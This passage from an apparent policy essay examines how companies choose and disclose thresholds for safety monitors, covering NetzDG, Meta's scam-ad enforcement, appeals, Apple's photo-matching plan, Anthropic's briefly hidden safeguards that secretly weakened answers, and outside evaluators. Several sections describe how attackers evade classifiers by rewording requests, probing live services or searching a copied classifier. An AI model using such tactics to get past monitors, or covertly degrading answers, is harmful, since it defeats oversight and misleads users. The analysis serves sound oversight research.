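A law can reverse a company's incentives. Suppose it makes the company pay in full for every missed harm, while the company still pays only a tenth of the cost of each false alarm. If the true cost of a missed harm is 10,000 times that of a false alarm, the cost to the company is 100,000 times as high. The company would then choose C, the operating point with the most false alarms, instead of B.

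Critics of Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) predicted this kind of over-blocking. Digiday's *Like taking a sledgehammer to fix a wristwatch* explains that, from 2018, the law required large platforms to remove illegal posts within 24 hours or seven days, depending on the case, or risk fines of up to €50 million. The research institute HIIG notes that judging whether a post is legal takes time, but platforms had only 24 hours for "manifestly unlawful" content. A legal analysis, *Enforcement Through the Network*, argued that the law encouraged platforms to remove lawful speech.

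The early figures did not show mass removals. The Counter Extremism Project found that removal rates for content reported under the law ranged from 10.8% on Twitter to 21.2% on Facebook. A platform that deleted reported posts without reviewing them would have removed much more. But if only 5% of the reported posts were illegal, even a removal rate of 10.8% would include a lot of over-blocking. Facebook also made the legal complaint form hard to fill out and preferred to remove posts under its own rules, so the figures leave out many removals that the law may have encouraged. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* concluded that the platforms' first reports contained too little information to establish the law's effect.

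Tech Policy Press' *Most comments deleted from social media platforms in Germany, France and Sweden* reports that later research found most deleted comments in those countries were legal. This doesn't prove that the law caused over-blocking either, because platforms also forbid plenty of legal speech, such as spam and insults. The article lists fear of fines as just one possible cause, alongside broader platform rules and pressure from the media. Such laws do create an incentive to over-block, but nobody has shown how large its effect was.

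### What predicts the direction

Institutions don't always drift towards permissive thresholds. Meta alone moved its thresholds for posts down in 2023 and up in 2025.

| Case | Direction | Who mainly paid for misses | Who mainly paid for false alarms | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, scam advertisers | Kept high | Scam victims | Advertisers and Meta | Fines that Meta expected to be smaller than the revenue |
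| Meta, October 2023 | Down | Targets of incitement, and Meta's reputation | Users in the region | The attack of 7 October |
| Meta, January 2025 | Up | Targets of abuse | Users and Meta | Complaints about censorship |
| YouTube, 2020 | More automatic removals | Viewers, and YouTube's reputation | Uploaders | The loss of human reviewers |
| UK police, 2024 | Up, then down | The police and crime victims | Misidentified people | A finding of bias, then complaints from forces |

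Who pays explains the scam ads and the police case. It also helps explain why Meta required 95% certainty to ban an advertiser but only 25% to hide some comments, since advertisers pay Meta and commenters don't. Part of that gap is justified, because hiding a comment does far less damage than banning a business.

The visibility of each kind of error explains more of the cases about posts. Anyone can take a screenshot of a violent post that a platform failed to remove, but few people notice when a platform removes a post by mistake. Robert Gorwa, who studies platforms at the Berlin Social Science Center, told The Markup that companies are "publicly roasted less for over-removal than under-removal".

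On AI services, unlike on social media, wrongful refusals are usually more visible than missed harms. A user can post a refusal online within a minute, while a missed harm happens in a private conversation. AI monitors should therefore be more likely than social media monitors to become more permissive over time, at least for ordinary harms such as scams, which people rarely trace back to a model.

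The latest scandal or penalty often determines when companies change their thresholds. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge exposed a missed case, and OpenAI now says it would refer the same account to the police. Anticipating a scandal can also lead a company to set a stricter threshold, as Anthropic's cautious launch of Fable 5 suggests. Thresholds may therefore tighten after a disaster and loosen as complaints build up, rather than drift steadily in one direction.

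These explanations fit the five cases partly because they came from those cases. Journalists and campaigners look for failures, so companies that set a sensible threshold and kept it are missing from the table.

### Making the company pay for both errors

Governments have often tried penalties for missed harm, but Meta's documents show how these can fail if a company treats fines as a business expense. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to one document, its revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk" was $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost.

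Even so, the threat of regulation had some effect. Executives gave Zuckerberg a plan to focus on countries where Meta feared regulators would act soon. Stone denies that Meta's policy is to act only when forced. But if the documents are right, larger penalties would have changed Meta's behaviour, at least in the countries that imposed them.

The company's ratio matches the true one when it bears the same share of the harm from misses and from false alarms. A law that raises the company's cost for misses should therefore also raise its cost for careless false alarms. Germany has tried something similar for copyright, with a law that makes platforms liable for infringing uploads but also includes safeguards for lawful ones. *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?* considers these safeguards potentially sufficient to satisfy the EU's top court.

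Liability is harder to apply to AI services because someone first has to trace the harm to the service. A person who loses money to a phishing email has no way of knowing whether a chatbot wrote it, let alone which one. Liability will probably work best for harms serious enough that the police seize the attacker's computer and find the chatbot conversations.

### Appeals, and a counterpart for victims

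Appeals force a company to deal with its false alarms, and most large platforms already offer them. YouTube corrected 161,000 mistakes through appeals in one quarter, although uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. An appeal also needs to be judged by a person or system that didn't make the original decision. In the hospital case, Meta's system automatically rejected the appeal because the same classifiers that had flagged the video were confident that it broke the rules.

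Other users could not appeal at all. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) found more than 300 cases in which the appeal mechanism malfunctioned, according to The Markup. Restrictions can be eased sooner for influential users. Meta began allowing some hostage videos again around 20 October, but only for accounts in a programme that guarantees extra human review. Other users had to wait until 16 November, which Meta blamed on limited review capacity.

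Even a successful appeal rarely changes the threshold. The Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of two videos but made no recommendations, so Meta announced that there would be no further updates, according to PBS's *Meta's oversight board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*. A company could learn from appeals by tracking how often they succeed near the threshold and reviewing the threshold if that rate rises.

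Appeals also push thresholds only upward, because a blocked user can appeal but someone harmed by a miss has no alarm to appeal against. Victims need a way to report misses, and someone has to read the reports. Most of the reports that Meta received in 2023 went unread.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved organisations, called trusted flaggers, a channel for reporting illegal content. One of them, the Lithuanian group Debunk.org, got Meta to take down 26,255 pages in 2025, along with an estimated 5.9 million ads, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). Meta's own systems had missed them. Flaggers can find such misses because ads are public, but they can't see private chatbot conversations, so reports about those would have to come from victims, banks or the police.

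### Separating the threshold from the product

A company can also let someone who isn't responsible for sales set the threshold. Meta's documents describe a case without that separation. In May 2025, staff found accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. The enforcement team proposed closing a small group of them, responsible for $2.8 million, but first wanted to confirm that the staff in charge of ad growth wouldn't object. Meta says those numbers were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

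Meta came closer to separation with a team dedicated to fraud by Chinese advertisers. In the second half of 2024, the team helped cut banned content's share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue from 19% to 9%. Then, according to one document, the team was "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone says the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

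The police had a kind of separation too, since a national council set the threshold and individual forces used the system. But the council represents the chiefs of those forces, and it gave in within a month. At both Meta and the police, the people who wanted a different threshold had influence over whoever controlled it. For separation to work, the threshold's owner would need a budget and the authority to refuse changes, which neither Meta nor the police tried. Appeals could perhaps go to the board of directors instead of the chief executive.

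An independent owner would have biases too. Someone who is blamed for every miss but gets no credit for a satisfied user will set the threshold too low, like the security analysts who escalated almost anything for fear of looking incompetent. Judging that person on both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate would help.

### Written sign-off

The weakest and easiest of these remedies is to have a named person sign a short document stating the threshold, the expected rate of each type of error, who bears the consequences of each, and when the decision expires. Ofcom's codes already require something similar of services that scan for images of child abuse, but there is little evidence yet on whether such records change the thresholds people choose.

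Writing a decision down does not guarantee a better one. The police council recorded that the higher threshold had greatly reduced bias and made the system less useful, and it still reversed the increase. The UK's data protection regulator learned of the bias only in late 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did, and called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it sooner (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)). If the regulator had automatically received a copy of the council's documents, the council would have had to defend the reversal to someone other than the forces that wanted it.

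An expiry date may be the most useful part of a sign-off. Meta described its October 2023 thresholds as temporary, but they were still in force two months later. If the sign-off had expired after 30 days, the old thresholds would have returned in November unless someone had signed an extension.

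## Whether thresholds should be published

A signed record makes staff accountable to one another for a threshold. Publishing the record would also make the company accountable to the people its monitor blocks and the people the monitor fails to protect, but attackers could read it too.

The threshold is one of several things a company could publish. The table compares how useful each would be to the public and to someone trying to get past the monitor.

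| What the company discloses | Use to the public | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The numerical threshold | Very little without the error rates | Very little, unless the attacker can see scores |
| The two error rates | Judging how the company traded one error against the other | Finding the harms or languages that the monitor handles badly |
| The policy text | Telling a mistaken block from an intended one | Learning which tasks to disguise |
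| The fact that an alarm went off | Appealing, or using another service | Learning whether each attempt worked |
| The reasons for the choice | Challenging the company's view of the costs | Almost none |

Error rates are informative even if the threshold stays secret, but a raw threshold means little without them because every monitor scores differently. Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers was an exception, because Meta's scores estimate the probability of fraud.

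### What disclosure offers users

Users can appeal a block only if they know about it, and appealing is much easier if they know the rule. In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block and allow. The list classes taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, and hiding malware from antivirus software as prohibited. An analyst who is blocked while examining a virus can tell that the classifier made a mistake. A penetration tester who is blocked while hiding malware from antivirus software knows that the block was intended, and can apply for verified access instead of complaining. But the list doesn't include error rates, so neither can tell how common mistakes are. Anthropic's August picture of its biology classifier doesn't show this either, because it has a boundary between allowed and blocked requests but no scale.

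Consent is a separate argument for publishing thresholds, and it is most persuasive when an alarm can send someone's words to a stranger. A person who knows that reviewers may read their conversation can decide what to type. Someone who knows roughly when a company calls the police can talk about a violent thought without assuming that the company will report them. Canada's Bill C-34 would require this kind of disclosure.

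Outsiders can also correct mistakes that insiders have reasons to leave alone. If the UK's data protection regulator had known that the police had gone back to a facial recognition threshold that gave more biased results, it might have objected.

### How published rates can mislead

Publishing error rates would let a school or a hospital compare AI services, but only if the companies counted errors the same way. A company that counts false alarms per conversation will look much worse than one that runs an identical monitor and counts them per message.

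Publishing miss rates creates a more serious problem because it rewards companies that don't look for misses. Suppose two companies' monitors each catch 90 of 100 harmful conversations. One company searches the conversations below its threshold, finds five of the ten misses, and reports a detection rate of 90 out of 95, or about 95%. The other never searches, so it knows only about the 90 it caught and could report 100%.

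A company that discloses a gap in its monitoring risks criticism it would have avoided if it had never found the gap. After Anthropic disclosed unmonitored traffic from its contractors, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) described the resulting change in Anthropic's assessment of past risk as a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

An independent body could avoid both problems by sending the same harmful and harmless requests to every company's live service. It would have to keep many of the requests secret and replace them often, or companies would tune their monitors to the test.

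### Error rates under EU law

In the EU, Article 15 of the Digital Services Act already requires many online services that use software to moderate users' posts to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of that software. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. Article 17 requires a service that removes a post to give the user its reasons and disclose whether it used automated means.

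The Act doesn't define accuracy or error, and the result can vary widely with the definition. In the second quarter of 2020, before the Act existed, the videos YouTube reinstated amounted to 1.4% of its removals but half of the appeals it received. A platform could call either figure its error rate, and neither counts harmful videos that YouTube failed to remove.

The European Commission has since issued templates for these reports. Platforms had to start collecting data in the common format in July 2025, and the first reports were due in early 2026. A common format makes the figures easier to compare but doesn't make them reliable. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined a related disclosure, the public database to which platforms submit their individual moderation decisions. They checked 353 million entries from eight large social media platforms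 against the platforms' own transparency reports. Many of the entries were inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies.

That study didn't test the error rates, which are probably harder to get right. A platform can count its removals automatically, but somebody has to judge which ones were mistakes, and outsiders usually have no second source for checking that judgement.

The breakdown by language could also help attackers. If a platform reported far more errors in Maltese than in English, a scammer would know which language to use. But scammers who write in Maltese can discover this by trying, and Maltese speakers need the published figure to argue for better protection.

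### What attackers could learn

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that only a military cipher's key should have to stay secret, because the enemy will eventually capture the design. Cryptographers still follow this principle. Anyone can read how a modern cipher works, but an attacker without the key might have to search about 10³⁸ possible keys, and the owner of a stolen key can replace it within seconds.

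The principle is a good argument against relying on a secret threshold for a monitor. If scores have two decimal places, there are about a hundred possible thresholds, and an attacker who could see the scores would find the right one in seven tries by repeatedly halving the range. Most attackers don't need to know the threshold, since they only have to find a wording that gets through, and the service shows them whether each attempt worked.

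The rest of the principle applies less well to learned classifiers. A good cipher stays strong after its design becomes public because all of its security is in the key, but a learned classifier has no key. Its mistakes are in its parameters, so anyone with a copy can search for them, and the company can't fix them just by changing a number.

Suppose one in every 1,000 rewordings of a harmful request gets past a monitor, and the company closes an account after five alarms. Someone probing the live service would need about 200 accounts to find a rewording that works. With a copy of the classifier, the same person could try a thousand rewordings in minutes without setting off an alarm. Knowing the threshold would then be useful, because the attacker would know when to stop searching.

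A company can publish its error rates and most of its policy while keeping the classifier and its live scores private. Showing users the score behind each refusal would be riskier than publishing the threshold, since attackers could see whether a rewording brought them closer to getting through. If a business relies entirely on a public filter, such as OpenAI's free one, attackers can already practise on that filter.

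Publishing a rule can also help people evade it. If a company announced that it reported users to the police only when they discussed a target, a weapon and a date, someone planning an attack would know to leave out the date. Publishing attack methods requires more care than publishing rules. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks scores a technique higher the easier it is to obtain, so publishing a working jailbreak raises its score.

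### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

Few companies have explained a threshold as fully as Apple did in 2021. It planned to have iPhones check photos against digital fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading the photos to iCloud. According to Apple's *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021), an account would need about 30 matches before anyone at Apple could view the matching photos. Apple aimed to wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year.

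Apple also published enough of its reasoning for outsiders to check it. In a test on 100 million ordinary photos, it had found three false matches, but it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. If errors were independent, a library of five million photos would have about a one in 35 trillion chance of reaching 30 false matches, well within the target. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because people take many nearly identical pictures, and whatever caused a false match in one photo could cause false matches in 29 others and so reach the threshold.

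A count of images is also much easier to exploit than a score. Someone who had 25 known abuse images could conclude from Apple's published threshold that the company would not report them.

Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted an early version of the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and published a working copy. Others soon used it to make unrelated pictures with matching fingerprints. Apple responded that this was not the final version, and that its servers would run a second, secret fingerprint check before anyone saw an account's pictures. The second check was Apple's closest thing to a key, because phone owners had no copy of it and Apple could replace it.

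Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. The one-in-a-trillion target had not satisfied critics, who mostly objected to phones scanning their owners' photos and feared that governments would demand searches for other kinds of pictures. People can debate a threshold once it is published, but publishing it can't win over those who oppose having the monitor at all.

### The safeguards that Anthropic hid

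Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with cybersecurity and biology safeguards that notified users when they switched a request to a weaker model. It designed another set of safeguards so that users wouldn't notice them. These covered requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips.

According to the system card's original description, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up AI development at companies whose safeguards might not match the risks.

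Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could still be large. Anthropic would be weakening 30% of the answers they received if they produced 0.1% of all traffic, or 1% if they were heavy users who produced 3%. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the affected requests were false alarms.

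The policy was public, in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but its use in any particular conversation was secret. Researchers noticed the paragraph within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the practice "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that he could lose access to the best models for his research in an "under the table fashion".

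Anthropic reversed the decision the day after launch. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic's system card, revised on 11 June, describes safeguards that send these requests to an Opus model. Users of Claude's apps see which model answered. Developers who call the model from their own software get a refusal with a category unless they have opted in to a fallback, in which case they get a marked answer from another model.

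The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. More false positives are a likely result of making safeguards visible. A rival developer who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice goes away, so a visible safeguard has to be harder to evade than a hidden one. If Anthropic achieved this by widening the safety margin, it would also block more people doing ordinary machine learning.

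Even so, hiding the alarm was probably a mistake. A well-funded rival could detect the weakened answers by sending the same questions to several models and comparing the results, while a student or a small company would be more likely to trust them. Users also can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost its easiest way of finding the classifier's mistakes.

Hidden weakening would also have made outside tests of the model impossible to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. The gap is confusing, but people can see that the refusals caused it. If Anthropic had secretly weakened the answers instead, testers would have had only one score and could not have separated the model's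 ability from the safeguard's effect.

Some of the criticism was about the restriction itself rather than secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. The reversal left the restriction on rivals in place, so it didn't address his objection.

Secrecy is easier to justify when an alarm only marks a conversation for later review and doesn't change the answer the user gets. Notifying the user immediately could prompt a real attacker to destroy evidence. For much the same reason, American and British law forbids banks to tell customers about certain reports of suspicious activity. An AI company can keep an individual flag secret during an investigation and still publish how many conversations its staff read.

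### Showing the evidence to outside reviewers

A company can also show its evidence to outsiders who agree to keep part of it confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". Outside evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions.

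How much the public learns depends on what the reviewers may publish. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it summarised the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's favourable verdict on the safeguards in one sentence, without giving error rates or the number of tests. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its safeguards as well as its models. Earlier access could help officials notice a bad threshold before launch, but users would still have to take the result on trust.

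For METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did. From the review, people who had read only the public report could learn that they had been too optimistic about the monitoring, without seeing the examples.

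Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. To its credit, Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. But a veto can distort the public record even if a company rarely uses it, because outsiders don't hear about the reviews it blocks.

Anthropic has since given up the veto for a new team of evaluators. In October it gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access similar to its own staff's. The company can't block their findings (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can still require redactions of some sensitive ones (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

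METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much of the argument is missing, but they can't check the missing part.

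Redactions are not always this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Evidence about monitors may be easier to share than evidence about research methods, since a monitor's error rate gives a competitor little help in building a stronger model.

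Reviewers with confidential access can also disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That threshold concerns how far AI can automate research, but a reviewer could challenge a monitor's operating point in the same way without publishing anything an attacker could use.

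OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. An agreed scope can be as restrictive as a redaction. If it covered a monitor's error rates but not which traffic the monitor reads, the assessors could confirm a 90% detection rate without learning that the monitor was switched off for thousands of contractors.

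In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, Monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose a scope that would avoid this for monitors of a company's own agents. They want evaluators working inside a company to test whether its monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and can themselves be trusted. Someone inside the company could also check that the threshold in use is the one staff tested. Outsiders can't confirm this from a published number, because the company could change the threshold after publishing it.

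A reliable review requires more than access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. Tests that use confidential data are difficult to repeat, but a second team with the same access could do it. Agreement between the two teams would be much stronger evidence than either team's findings alone.

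None of these arrangements helps someone whose request a monitor has just blocked. An evaluator inside Anthropic might know how often the classifiers stop legitimate virology questions, but only Anthropic can tell a blocked virologist that an alarm went off and which rule caused it.
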